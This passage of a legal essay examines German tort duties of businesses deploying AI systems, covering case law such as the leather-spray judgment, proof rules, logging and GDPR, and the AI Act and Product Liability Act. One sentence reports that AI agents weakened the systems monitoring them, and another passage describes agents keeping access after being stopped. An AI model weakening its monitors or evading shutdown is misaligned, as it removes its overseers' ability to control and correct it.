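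The private seller who uses an agent to advertise her furniture is more likely to overlook an email about a fault. If the agent endangers others, the provider may itself have to disable the faulty function. Samsung did something similar when it used an update to stop its fire-prone Galaxy Note 7 phones from charging. Brenner, who gives this example, thinks courts have concentrated on warnings and recalls mainly because older products offered no other option.

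### The leather spray

The BGH's *Lederspray-Urteil*, a criminal judgment of 6 July 1990 (2 StR 549/89), concerned managers who had waited for proof. From late autumn 1980, a group of companies that made leather sprays received reports that customers had coughs, fever and breathing trouble. Many went to hospital with fluid in their lungs, and some needed intensive care. The companies reversed a change to the silicone oil, then removed the oil, then returned to an earlier supplier of another ingredient, but the reports continued. In April 1981 they halted production and sales of some sprays, but resumed after a few days because their own chemists had found nothing.

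On 12 May 1981 the managers held a special meeting. The chief chemist told them that nothing so far indicated that the sprays were toxic. They decided to commission outside tests and improve the labels, and to consider stopping sales or recalling the sprays only if the tests revealed a "real product defect" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The recall began in September 1983, after the federal health authorities intervened. The Landgericht Mainz based its main convictions on 38 injuries after the meeting.

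The BGH acquitted the chemist but upheld the convictions of four managers for causing bodily harm, although nobody had identified the harmful substance. The Mainz judges had excluded every other cause. The illnesses had followed a strikingly similar course, and animals exposed to the sprays had suffered comparable lung damage. The BGH held that not knowing the substance was no reason to delay the recall. Better labels could not reach cans already in the shops, and the authorities' view that milder measures were still sufficient did not excuse the managers. Customers' health took priority over the cost of a recall and the damage to the companies' reputation. The BGH left room for an exception where customers face only slight harm and a recall could ruin the company, but leather sprays made up only 6 to 8% of turnover.

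They also held that the managers had a duty to act even if they had not been careless when they first put the sprays on sale. A deployer that tested its system thoroughly before launch can't rely on those tests once people start getting hurt.

The criminal judges left open whether civil law imposes the same duties, and Brenner thinks that deriving a civil recall duty from the judgment reads too much into it. That doubt matters most to an owner who wants a free repair. Someone injured by the spray is less affected, because the criminal provision on causing bodily harm is a protective statute, and a manager who violates it will normally owe damages under § 823(2).

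### Halting an activity

Of the 38 injuries after the meeting, 28 involved cans that had already left the companies, and the judges needed a duty to recall only for these. The other ten involved cans that the companies made or sold afterwards. The judges held that the managers had actively caused these ten injuries, since the companies could have stopped making and selling the cans. When a deployer leaves a chatbot online after learning that it injures people, the situation is closer to these ten cases.

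Sometimes an activity only has to stop temporarily. Under Bavarian public law, the authorities can close ski slopes while machines are grooming them, and can order this for a whole season in advance. Gesetze Bayern's *Ski- und Skibobfahren, Rodeln* refers to a 2014 decision of the administrative court in Munich and explains that grooming creates dangerous obstacles for anyone on the slope. The closure must therefore apply to everyone, not only to people who walk uphill on skis. These rules govern what authorities may do, not damages claims, but a tort court could apply the same reasoning to a chatbot whose provider is replacing the underlying model. The deployer could take the chatbot offline until someone has rerun the saved test questions.

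### When the deployer knows of harm

A deployer that knows its system is injuring people must stop whatever is causing the injuries. Neither lost sales nor the lack of an explanation for the system's behaviour excuses a failure to do so. The cosmetic clinic that switched off its chatbot as soon as it received a warning letter reacted in time, though it lost the case about the chatbot's earlier answers.

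How much the deployer has to stop depends on the pattern of errors. The leather-spray judges distinguished the sprays from "Ausreißer", the occasional faulty items that even good mass production cannot entirely avoid and that may not make a manufacturer criminally liable. A language model will produce an odd answer now and then, and nobody could run one if every such answer required a shutdown. But a wrong answer about bleach is seldom an isolated fault, because the next customer who asks the same question may well get it too. The hardware chain should at least stop the chatbot from answering questions about mixing chemicals. It can probably leave the advice on paint colours running if it can separate the two.

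Managers cannot leave the decision to one another. In the leather-spray case, each manager ran his own department, but the BGH held that all of them were responsible in a crisis affecting the whole company. No manager could order a recall alone, so each had to do what was possible and reasonable to bring about a joint decision. The same would apply to the directors of a firm whose AI agent is endangering people, even if only one of them is in charge of IT.

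### When the deployer only suspects it

The sprays had long been sold without such complaints, and the injuries were few compared with the number of cans sold. The Landgericht still found the managers negligent for injuries that followed a report of 14 February 1981, three months before the meeting. They could be negligent without knowing the cause by then, or even being sure that there was one.

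Knowing that AI systems make mistakes in general does not oblige a deployer to stop using one. The BGH looked for concrete signs of danger in the poplar case and the case of the care-home resident with dementia. For an AI deployer, such a sign could be a customer's report, several odd answers on one subject, or a notice from the provider.

An accident at another deployer can also be a concrete sign of danger. In *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015), a judgment on pacemakers (VI ZR 284/12), the BGH accepted that a device can be defective because its product group has a raised risk of failure, without proof that the particular device is faulty. The court relied on the patients' vulnerability and the exceptional harm a failure could do. The case arose under the Product Liability Act and is only an analogy for the safety duty. But a hospital that learns its version of a diagnostic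 tool has missed strokes elsewhere could hardly defend itself by saying its own copy has not missed one yet.

A deployer should usually have to stop on weaker suspicion than a manufacturer. A recall is expensive and hard to reverse, whereas the hardware chain can block its chatbot from discussing a subject within minutes and lift the block the next day. The best objection is that a competitor or a prankster could use false reports to keep a chatbot offline. But the chain can often check the log quickly to see whether the chatbot gave the reported answer, and it can block the subject during the check.

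Failing to reproduce a chatbot's dangerous answer proves little. If the chatbot gives that answer one time in a hundred, someone who repeats the question ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing only harmless answers. The spray companies made a similar error when they resumed sales in April 1981 because the laboratory had found nothing.

A person in danger may be able to go to court before being injured. According to Schwenzer and Schmidt, some writers base the duty to recall partly on § 1004 and treat an immediate threat as equivalent to an interference. Suppose the heating contractor's agent has twice set a building's water to a scalding temperature, and both times someone noticed before anyone was hurt. On this view, the tenant could ask a court to order the contractor to remove the danger.

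### Having the means ready

No published German judgment holds that a deployer must prepare a way to stop its AI system. Claimants would have to derive that duty from older cases.

Courts could start with the general formula, which the BGH (2022) repeated in the furniture-store case. It requires precautions, and people take those before an accident. The store in that case kept a cleaner on call, but the judges did not say that every store must.

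Under the leather-spray judgment, a duty to end a danger may also allow no delay. A deployer that needs three weeks to find out who can switch off its agent cannot comply with such a duty. That inability may not excuse it, because under the established German doctrine of Übernahmeverschulden, a person is careless to take on an activity whose dangers they cannot control. Courts apply this doctrine to doctors who attempt operations beyond their skill.

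The care-home judgment went further and required the home to prepare, by choosing a safe room before the resident tried to climb out.

Extending this reasoning to AI deployers is an argument by analogy, and it has two weaknesses. The home could recognise the danger from one man's condition, whereas a deployer may know only that systems of this kind sometimes fail. A secured window can also prevent the accident, while an off switch only limits how long a malfunction lasts. The analogy is strongest for an agent that can heat water, make payments or change a patient's medication, because one mistake can do serious harm and an uncontrolled agent can repeat it many times before anybody notices. It is weak for a chatbot that only discusses low-risk subjects, but removing a chat window takes so little preparation that this will rarely matter.

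A deployer that must be able to stop its system does not always have to keep someone watching it. The BGH did not expect constant supervision of the car wash, where collisions were rare and minor. A wallpaper shop can therefore leave its chatbot unattended overnight. The heating contractor needs at least an alarm that wakes someone, or a temperature limit that the agent cannot change. The AI Act and the Road Traffic Act already require stop functions for some systems. A court would find it easier to extend that requirement because engineers know how to build them.

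### What stopping involves

The smallest step is to disable one function. While the faulty care beds awaited refitting, manufacturers had to ask customers to keep them unplugged except when adjusting them, according to LAGuS (2015), the health and social affairs office of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. Patients kept their beds, but the measure depended on nurses and relatives pulling out the plug every time, and LAGuS still considered the fire risk unacceptable. If a deployer needs to disable a function, blocking it centrally is more reliable than telling staff not to use it.

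The parties may dispute whether a partial stop is enough. The BGH's *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015, VI ZR 327/12) concerned implanted defibrillators with a magnetic switch that could fail. The manufacturer had recommended deactivating the switch, but the claim was for the cost of surgery to replace the device. The BGH sent the case back for the lower court to establish whether deactivation would have been enough. The same issue would arise if an AI deployer blocked one kind of question and its chatbot then gave the dangerous advice in reply to another.

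When a function stops, people usually have to take over its work. The pharmacy needs someone who can answer questions about doses and has access to the information the chatbot used. This is easy in the first month and harder after three years, when the experienced employees have left and the rest have lost practice. The pharmacy therefore has to test now and then whether its staff can still cope, for example by working without the chatbot for an hour a month.

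Closing an agent's program does not necessarily end its access rights. The agent may have started scheduled tasks, passed work to other agents or stored a password that still works. The deployer can prepare by giving each agent its own login, keeping a list of what that login opens, and making sure that one person can cancel all of that access at once. AI developers reported in 2026 that some of their agents had weakened the systems monitoring them, so a deployer should not rely on a stop that the agent has to carry out or can alter. The heating contractor can block the agent at the boiler, where the agent has no rights to change anything.

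Stopping an agent does not undo its earlier actions. A sales stop alone would not have prevented the 28 leather-spray injuries from cans already in circulation. If the farm supplier switches off its pesticide adviser, the farmers who wrote down a wrong mixture yesterday still have it. The supplier has to contact them, so it needs records of who received the answer. A changed setting is easier to reverse if the agent's software saves the previous value. A payment or a published accusation may be impossible to take back, so the deployer should require a delay or a person's approval first.

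Sometimes only the provider can shut the system down. The hardware chain cannot shut down a model on someone else's servers, but it can remove the chat window from its website, which ends the danger to its customers. Ending the danger is harder when the provider's system holds the deployer's passwords and acts on its own schedule. In the leather-spray case, the BGH rejected the argument that the companies had no legal power over cans in other people's shops, because their actual ability to influence events was decisive. A deployer in a similar position should use whatever it controls, for instance by changing the passwords and telling its bank to refuse the agent's payments. Before launch, it can also ask the provider for an emergency number that is staffed at night. If the provider refuses and the system could seriously injure someone, using it anyway may be a breach of duty.

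### When stopping does the harm

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort incoming scans so that doctors see the urgent ones first, and a radiologist notices that it has ranked several head injuries far too low. If she switches the system off, the eighty waiting scans return to the order in which they arrived and a stroke patient may be at the bottom of the list, but if she leaves it on, the next head injury may wait too long.

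Courts have dealt with similar conflicts in cases about medical devices. Replacing a pacemaker requires surgery, which has its own risks, and removing a faulty care bed can leave a patient lying on something worse. The safety duty requires the measure that best protects the people in danger, which need not be an immediate shutdown. The hospital might keep the ranking but have a doctor look at every head scan straight away, call in a colleague, and switch the system off in the morning when there are enough staff to sort by hand. An operator that balances a power grid with AI could switch to conventional controls region by region, since disconnecting everything at once might cause a blackout.

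Deployers will be tempted to stretch this argument, so a court should ask who would suffer from the stop. Harm to patients is a reason for a slower transition, but the hospital's overtime bill is not, because the judges in the leather-spray case put customers' health before the companies' costs. A slower transition also needs an end date and some protection in the meantime. Otherwise it repeats the managers' decision of May 1981 to wait for more tests.

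The hospital also cannot easily defend itself by pointing to a difficulty it created. If the night shift can no longer sort scans because the hospital stopped training them, an immediate shutdown may be too dangerous, and the radiologist is then right to leave the system running. The hospital may still be liable to the patient who waited too long, since it could have kept a trained doctor on call.

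## Proof: how a victim shows that a duty was broken

To win, the patient whose scan waited too long would have to show what the hospital did and failed to do, usually without having seen any of it. Under § 823(1) the claimant must prove the injury, the breach of duty, fault, the loss and the causal links between them. Under § 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure (Zivilprozessordnung, ZPO) the judges must be convinced with a certainty sufficient for practical life, even if some doubt remains conceivable. Showing that her version is more likely than the defendant's is not enough. The judges may estimate only the amount of the loss. If they are still unsure after hearing the evidence, the party with the burden of proof loses.

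### What the victim cannot see

Proof is difficult partly because people can find out little about how a learning system reaches its results. According to the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a legislative proposal, this opacity can make it hard or too expensive for victims even to identify the person who is liable, and some may never claim.

But a victim often doesn't need an explanation of the model. The safety duty concerns what people at the business did, so the visitor who breathed chlorine gas need not find out why the chatbot recommended the mixture. The visitor does have to find out whether the hardware chain asked its chatbot about bleach before launch, and only the chain knows that. Injured people had the same problem with factories long before AI.

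The model's opacity is a bigger obstacle when the claimant has to prove causation. If the chatbot gives the dangerous answer only rarely, the chain can admit skipping the test but argue that the test would probably have missed the mistake.

### The fowl pest case

In November 1963 a vet vaccinated a farmer's chickens. Fowl pest broke out within days and killed more than 4,000 of them. In *Hühnerpest* (1968), the BGH accepted that bacteria had got into the vaccine, probably when the manufacturer's employees filled the larger bottles by hand, and had reactivated the virus. Nobody could establish whether anyone had been careless. The appeal court had let the farmer claim through the vet's contract with the manufacturer, but the BGH rejected that route, so she had to rely on tort law without being able to prove fault.

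The judges therefore shifted part of the burden of proof to the manufacturer. The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer must then explain how the defect arose and show that it was not to blame, because it organises production and can investigate it, while an outsider has practically no chance of doing so. The judges pointed out that the same reasoning already underlies § 831 of the Civil Code and § 836, on collapsing buildings. The vaccine company could not show that it was not to blame. Its own expert thought its methods met normal requirements, but he had also recommended improvements that were neither technically nor financially excessive.

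The BGH left open whether the rule covered small businesses until a case in which a pudding served at a 1989 wedding breakfast gave the bride and other guests salmonella poisoning (VI ZR 11/91). It applied the rule to the owner of the small restaurant, because a guest knows as little about a family kitchen as about a factory. It did not apply the rule to the owner's wife, who had made the pudding, because she did not own the business. The owner could still clear himself, and he had to test ingredients from a reliable supplier only when there was a particular reason.

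A deployer that has built or trained its own system, like the farm supplier with its pesticide adviser, is close enough to a manufacturer for a court to apply the rule to it. For a deployer that rents a model, the arguments are more evenly balanced. The reasons the judges gave in 1968 apply well to the hardware chain, because it decides what to test and keeps whatever records there are. § 836, from which the judges took part of their reasoning, also has nothing to do with manufacturing. But in the pudding case the judges stressed that they were not transferring the rule to services, because the main thing the restaurant supplied was food, and a chatbot's advice looks more like a service. The chain could also argue that it understands the rented model no better than the victim does.

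That last argument applies only to the model. The chain runs its tests and filters and handles complaints within its own business, so a court could require it to account for them without making it explain a neural network. This would be a modest extension, but for more than a century courts have refused to make a similar one for people injured by falling trees.

Some victims do not need the extension. If the victim has a contract with the business or is negotiating one, § 280(1) of the Civil Code makes the business disprove its fault. This may cover a visitor who was about to buy cleaning products from the chain. Patients also benefit from § 630h, which reverses the burden of proof in certain situations. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages consider that section applicable to AI-supported examinations and diagnoses too. The ordinary burden of proof is hardest on people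 who never dealt with the deployer.

### Prima facie proof

German judges may infer cause or fault from a typical course of events, an inference known as prima facie proof (Anscheinsbeweis). In a rear-end collision, the standard example, experience suggests that the driver behind was too close, too fast or not paying attention. The BGH's *Haftungsverteilung bei Auffahrunfall auf der Autobahn* (2016) applied this to motorways. The driver behind can defeat the inference by showing that the car in front had just changed lanes, but an unproven allegation is not enough. In December 2024 the court held that the inference can apply even if a motorcyclist falls over behind a braking car without touching it, as Haufe reports (VI ZR 18/24).

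Courts can draw the same inference for safety duties. In a judgment of 14 December 1993 (VI ZR 271/92), the BGH allowed it where the very danger the duty was meant to counter had occurred. The headnote appears in HVBG's *Regeln des Beweises des ersten Anscheins bei Verletzung der Verkehrssicherungspflicht* (1994), a bulletin of the statutory accident insurers. The usual case involves ice. In a dispute that reached the BGH in 2013 (III ZR 326/12), the lower court had presumed that a fall during gritting hours would not have happened on a gritted path, according to the legal database Omnilex (2013). The BGH (2025) later held that a person's failure to clear a path is in principle the decisive cause of the resulting accident, and that the injured person loses the whole claim only if their carelessness was beyond all comprehension (VI ZR 357/24).

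For AI, the inference mainly helps to prove causation. If a pharmacy had no check on the doses its chatbot recommends, and the chatbot recommends a wrong one, the danger that the check was meant to prevent has occurred. The inference rarely helps to prove the breach itself. Even carefully run chatbots make mistakes, so experience doesn't suggest carelessness whenever one is wrong. An exception might be an obvious question that the chatbot always gets wrong, like the one about the doctors' titles in Hamm, because anybody who had tried it would have noticed.

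The strength of the inference also depends on which precaution was missing. With the invented figures used earlier, a filter stops 90% of wrong doses, so the lack of one very probably explains an injury. A yearly sample of 300 random answers has only about a 3% chance of containing a wrong dose, so a pharmacy that skipped it was careless but almost certainly did not cause the accident by doing so. A claimant therefore has a stronger case if it rests on the missing filter.

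### The duty to give an account

A defendant can usually just deny what the claimant alleges. But if the claimant stands outside the events and cannot investigate them, while the defendant knows the facts and can fairly be expected to disclose them, the defendant has a secondary burden of explanation (sekundäre Darlegungslast). It must describe specifically what happened, or the court treats the allegation as admitted under § 138(3) ZPO. In the leading diesel judgment of 25 May 2020 (VI ZR 252/19), a car buyer could not know who in Volkswagen's management had been aware of the software that cheated emissions tests. Volkswagen did not give a sufficient account, so the BGH treated the buyer's allegation as true.

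A pharmacy in this position would have to state who tested its chatbot and when, what questions they asked, which filters were active and what complaints had come in. A general claim that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly would not be enough. This duty to give details is probably the most useful tool for victims of AI systems, because it needs no new law and covers facts they can't see. But it does not reverse the burden of proof. Once the pharmacy has given a specific account, the claimant has to refute it.

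### The exploding bottle

In 1990 a nine-year-old girl was fetching mineral water from her parents' cellar when a returnable bottle exploded and injured her eye. The glass had been damaged, but perhaps only after the bottle left the bottling plant. Normally she would have had to prove that the damage happened before then. The BGH held in 1995 that the burden shifts to the manufacturer if it failed in its duty to ascertain and secure the condition of its products (Befundsicherungspflicht, VI ZR 158/94). The manufacturer's checks need not exclude every explosion, but they must reduce the risk significantly. The plant processed 15,000 bottles an hour, so each inspector later in the process had to judge about four a second for damage, cleanliness, filling and labelling. The judges thought it highly unlikely that inspectors would notice a chip of a few millimetres at that speed. They sent the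 claim for pain and suffering back to the lower court.

If a court applied this to deployers, it could require a business that does not seriously check its chatbot to prove that a dangerous answer did not come from its own settings or data. The court would closely examine whether having an employee approve an answer every few seconds counts as a serious check.

### One wrong dose, with and without logs

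Suppose that in April a man asks the pharmacy's chatbot how many painkillers his elderly neighbour may take each day. The chatbot gives a figure three times the safe dose. He tells her, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. She has never dealt with the pharmacy, so she can sue only in tort. The pharmacy installed the dose filter in January, but an employee switched it off in March because it was blocking correct answers, and forgot to switch it back on.

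If the pharmacy kept logs, the claim is straightforward. The pharmacy has to give a specific and truthful account, and the court can order it to produce records that the neighbour has referred to (§ 142 ZPO). The log contains the man's question and the chatbot's answer, and the settings history contains the date the filter was turned off. An expert can run the stored answer through the filter, and if the filter would have stopped it, the neighbour has proved causation without a presumption.

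If there are no logs, the man can testify to the answer he received, and a judge may well believe him. The breach is harder to prove. The pharmacist describes in detail, and in good faith, how the filter was installed and tested in January, but nobody remembers what happened in March. The pharmacy has given its account and the neighbour cannot refute it, so she loses even though she is right. The prima facie rule does not help her, because it only links a proven breach to the injury.

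In a second version of the case, the filter was running, but this was one of the errors it misses. The table compares the two versions, assuming that the judge believes the man and that the duty required only the filter.

| What really happened | Logs | Ordinary burden of proof | Burden reversed as in the fowl pest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter was off | Kept | Neighbour wins | Neighbour wins |
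| Filter was off | None | Pharmacy probably wins | Neighbour probably wins |
| Filter was on | Kept | Pharmacy wins | Pharmacy wins |
| Filter was on | None | Pharmacy wins | Neighbour probably wins |

The burden of proof determines the outcome only when there are no logs to show what happened. Under the present rules, a careless deployer can therefore gain by keeping no records, while a careful one has good reason to keep them in case a court extends the 1968 rule.

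### Are missing logs a breach, or obstruction?

A court could remove the careless deployer's advantage by treating the missing logs as a breach of the safety duty, but this argument works only if earlier logs would have revealed the problem. For example, ten customers might already have received wrong doses that month, and a review would have found them. The duty exists to prevent injuries, and a log of the April conversation would not have prevented the neighbour's. The case law on bottles does not support the argument either, because the BGH stated in 1992 that the manufacturer's duty to secure the condition of its products is a duty to run a control procedure that works, not a duty to document.

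A victim may also be able to rely on obstruction of evidence (Beweisvereitelung). If a party culpably destroys or withholds evidence that it should have realised would matter in a lawsuit, the court may ease the other side's burden of proof or even reverse it. A pharmacy that deletes the conversation after the neighbour's lawyer has written to it would have little defence. One that automatically deletes all conversations after thirty days, and hears of the accident in the third month, has done nothing culpable. The position is less clear if a pharmacy never recorded anything, because a court would first need to find a duty to create the evidence. Medical law contains such a duty. Under § 630h(3), if doctors fail to record a necessary measure, courts presume that they did not take it. Judges developed this rule before parliament wrote it into the Civil Code in 2013, so they could conceivably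 develop a similar one for dangerous AI systems. But doctors keep records chiefly for the patient's further treatment, and records of chatbot conversations have no comparable purpose.

Data protection law, however, limits record-keeping. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires businesses to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Questions to a pharmacy are often health data, which have extra protection. A personal injury claim can expire as late as thirty years after the event, but a pharmacy could not justify keeping every conversation that long in case of a lawsuit.

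The conflict is limited because most of the records that settle a dispute about breach contain no personal data. The pharmacy can keep its test questions and results, model versions and history of filter settings indefinitely. In the example, one line about the filter in March decides the case. The pharmacy could sensibly delete conversations after a few months but keep any that relate to a complaint, which the GDPR permits where a business needs the data for legal claims. It can also offer customers a copy of the chat.

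The GDPR sometimes even helps the victim. Under Article 15, people can demand a copy of the data a business holds about them, and in 2023 the European Court of Justice held that a dental patient could use this right to prepare a malpractice claim (C-307/22). This does not help if the business holds no data or cannot tell whose conversation it was.

### The directive that never came

The Commission's 2022 proposal would have left liability itself to national law and changed only the rules of evidence. It had two main parts.

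Article 3 concerned high-risk AI systems, a category from the AI Act. A victim who presented enough facts to make a claim plausible could ask a court to order the provider or deployer to disclose evidence. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would presume a breach of the defendant's duty of care, which the defendant could try to rebut.

Article 4 concerned the link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. Courts would presume that link under three conditions:

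- the claimant proved the fault, or the court presumed it because the defendant had withheld evidence, and the duty in question was meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output;
- the claimant proved that the output had caused the damage.

For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. The European Commission chose not to reverse the burden of proof because it feared that higher liability risks would hold back innovation.

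The directive would have done little for the neighbour in the pharmacy case. The chatbot would probably not have been high-risk unless it counted as a medical device, so she would have had no right to disclosure. She would still have had to prove that the filter was off. Wagner doubted in 2022 that the directive would do much against deployers, because he expected their duties to remain few. He saw some practical use for it in cases that product liability does not cover, such as damage to a person's reputation.

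The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal. It expected no agreement and said it would consider another proposal or a different approach (Euronews, 2025). *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the American vice-president criticised European AI rules that same week. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October 2025 (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).

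### Whether German courts could get there alone

In 2022 the Commission expected national courts to adapt their rules case by case to reach just results. It regarded this as a problem because businesses could not predict or insure their liability. German experience supports the prediction that courts would adapt. In the fowl pest case, the judges reversed the burden of proof although no statute required it. In the same judgment they refused to make manufacturers liable without fault, which they considered a matter for the legislator. Judges who leave strict liability to the legislator could still change who has to prove whether a deployer was careless.

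German courts can already do most of what Article 4 of the proposed AI Liability Directive would have allowed. Under prima facie proof, they can infer that a proven breach caused the harm the duty was meant to prevent, and the proposal's three conditions describe much the same inference. But German courts need a typical course of events, while the proposal required only reasonable likelihood. A deployer that skipped a precaution with a one-in-three chance of preventing the error might have faced the European presumption but would probably escape the German inference.

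Article 3 is harder to replace because the secondary burden of explanation and § 142 ZPO apply only once a lawsuit has begun. The claimant must therefore risk paying the other side's costs before learning what the deployer's records contain. Judges have occasionally derived rights to information from the principle of good faith (§ 242 of the Civil Code), but these generally require an existing legal relationship, which an injured stranger lacks until she can establish her claim. The disclosure rules in the reformed Product Liability Act will fill part of this gap for claims against providers. If the deployer is not also a manufacturer, the neighbour would still have to sue before finding out about the filter.

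## What legislation covers and how it affects judge-made duties

Three statutes matter for AI accidents: the Product Liability Act, the EU's AI Act and, for self-driving vehicles, the Road Traffic Act. Each covers only certain systems or defendants, and none sets out a deployer's general duty to the people its system might hurt. Courts must still define that duty under § 823(1). Claimants and deployers will both cite these statutes when they dispute whether a deployer did enough.

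### The AI Act's duties for deployers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are, or help to make safe, a product that an independent body has to check before sale, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because of their purpose. Annex III of the Act lists these purposes, which include sorting job applications, assessing creditworthiness and ranking emergency patients. Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to:

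- take measures to ensure that staff use it according to the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, so far as the deployer controls them;
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions;
- inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use, if there is reason to think that even proper use may endanger people;
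- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the logs the system generates automatically, so far as the deployer controls them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise;
- tell employees before using such a system at work, and tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them.

Article 26 sets no interval or sample size for monitoring. The duty depends on the provider's instructions, so a provider that writes thin instructions leaves its customers with a thin duty. A town can learn far more from the FLL guidelines about inspecting a poplar than a hospital can from Article 26 about checking its scan software.

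Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stay alert to the tendency to trust the system too much. Article 26 requires deployers to choose an overseer who has the authority to stop the system. A night-shift doctor who needs the IT director's permission to stop the scan software lacks that authority.

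The Act imposes few duties on deployers of systems that are not high-risk. Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. The hardware chain can comply with these rules even if its chatbot recommends mixing bleach with toilet cleaner.

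The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the purposes in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Most of Article 50 kept its original date. If a scan tool injures a patient before the high-risk duties apply, the judge-made duty is the main source of rules for the clinic's conduct.

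### What the German implementing act leaves to civil law

Germany's implementing act of 22 July 2026, the KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July. It covers authorities, support for innovation and fines (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026, § 1). The federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, supervises most AI systems, and the financial regulator, BaFin, supervises those directly connected with regulated financial business.

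Anyone can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur about a breach of the AI Act (§ 8). The authorities can inspect systems remotely, for example through programming interfaces (§ 11). A deployer that refuses someone an explanation guaranteed by Article 86 of the AI Act, for instance of an AI-assisted credit decision, risks a fine of up to €50,000 (§ 15). Under the AI Act itself, fines for breaching Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authorities do not fine public bodies (§ 17).

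The KI-MIG contains no rule on civil liability. A successful complaint can lead to a dangerous system being taken off the market, but the complainant receives no compensation. The KI-MIG also does not oblige a civil court to accept an authority's finding that a deployer broke the rules, though an injured person can submit the authority's decision as evidence. Competition law does bind courts to such findings, which helps the victims of cartels.

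Parliament amended the Whistleblower Protection Act to include breaches of the AI Act, so it now covers, for example, a hospital employee who reports that nobody oversees a high-risk system. This could help victims indirectly, because outsiders may otherwise never learn of the omission.

The government must evaluate the KI-MIG after 18 months and again after three years, but these evaluations cover the structure of the authorities, not compensation for victims (§ 19).

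### The new Product Liability Act

The Bundestag passed the new Product Liability Act on 8 October 2026, and the Federal Law Gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The draft covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, according to *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*, a summary by the law firm McDermott.

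The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), contains the rules in detail. The enacted wording may differ in places because the legal affairs committee submitted its own recommendation before the vote (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*).

The bill treats software as a product however the manufacturer supplies it (§ 2), except for free and open-source software developed or provided outside a business. The manufacturer is liable without fault if a defect injures someone's body or health, including medically recognised harm to mental health, or damages private property or private data (§ 1). The bill does not cover harm to reputation, damage to property used only for work, or money lost without any covered injury or damage.

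Courts must take into account how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety (§ 7). A manufacturer that can still supply updates remains in control of the product and is responsible for defects that arise during that time (§ 8). It can therefore be liable for failing to supply a security update.

It is less clear whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a defect. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes (C-65/20). A reader who followed the tip injured her skin, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The recitals of the new EU directive also distinguish information from products, so a provider could argue that its chatbot's answer about bleach is just information. The better reply is that a newspaper only carries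 advice that a person wrote, while a chatbot's software generates the advice and is supposed to do so safely. No court has decided this yet.

A deployer that only uses someone else's system is not its manufacturer. It can become one in several ways:

- It develops the system or has it developed (§ 3). The cosmetic clinic in Hamm, whose chatbot an outside firm built for it, may come under this rule. Selling the system is unnecessary, because a business that uses its own software for the first time puts it into service (§ 6).
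- It puts its own name or trade mark on the system and so appears to be the manufacturer (§ 3). This could happen to the hardware chain if it gives a rented chatbot its own brand.
- It substantially changes the system without the manufacturer's consent and then puts it into service or makes it available (§ 5). Unless product safety law has its own test, a change counts if the original risk assessment did not provide for it and it creates or increases a danger.

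A business that builds its own software is a manufacturer even if it uses the software only internally, because putting it into service is enough to make it one. Januschewsky says that purely internal use does not make a business a manufacturer, which is right for a tax adviser who writes letters with ChatGPT but too broad for a business that built the software itself.

The farm supplier that trained an open model to advise on pesticides could argue under § 5 that it had consent, since the model's licence probably allowed changes. That argument is unlikely to protect it, because a court could treat the finished advice system as a product that the supplier developed. A manufacturer that modified a product can escape liability under § 9 if the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect, but this will be very hard to show for a further-trained neural network.

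| Deployer | High-risk under the AI Act? | Manufacturer under the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware chain with a rented chatbot | No | Only if it appears under the chain's own brand |
| Pharmacy with a rented chatbot | Only if it is a medical device that needs outside checks | Only if it appears under the pharmacy's own brand |
| Clinic with a bought scan tool | Probably | No, unless the clinic substantially changes it |
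| Farm supplier with its own pesticide adviser | No | Probably |
| Employer with a bought program that sorts applications | Yes | No, unless the employer substantially changes it |

The entry in the middle column can change depending on how a system is used. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank emergency patients when the chatbot's provider never intended that use.

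A deployer that counts as a manufacturer is also subject to the new rules on evidence. Under the directive that the German Act implements, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

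The neighbour who received three times the safe dose could therefore use these rules to obtain the filter's history from the pharmacy if the pharmacy had put its own brand on the chatbot. If the chatbot carried the provider's name, she could use them only against the provider, which may not know that a pharmacy employee switched off the filter.

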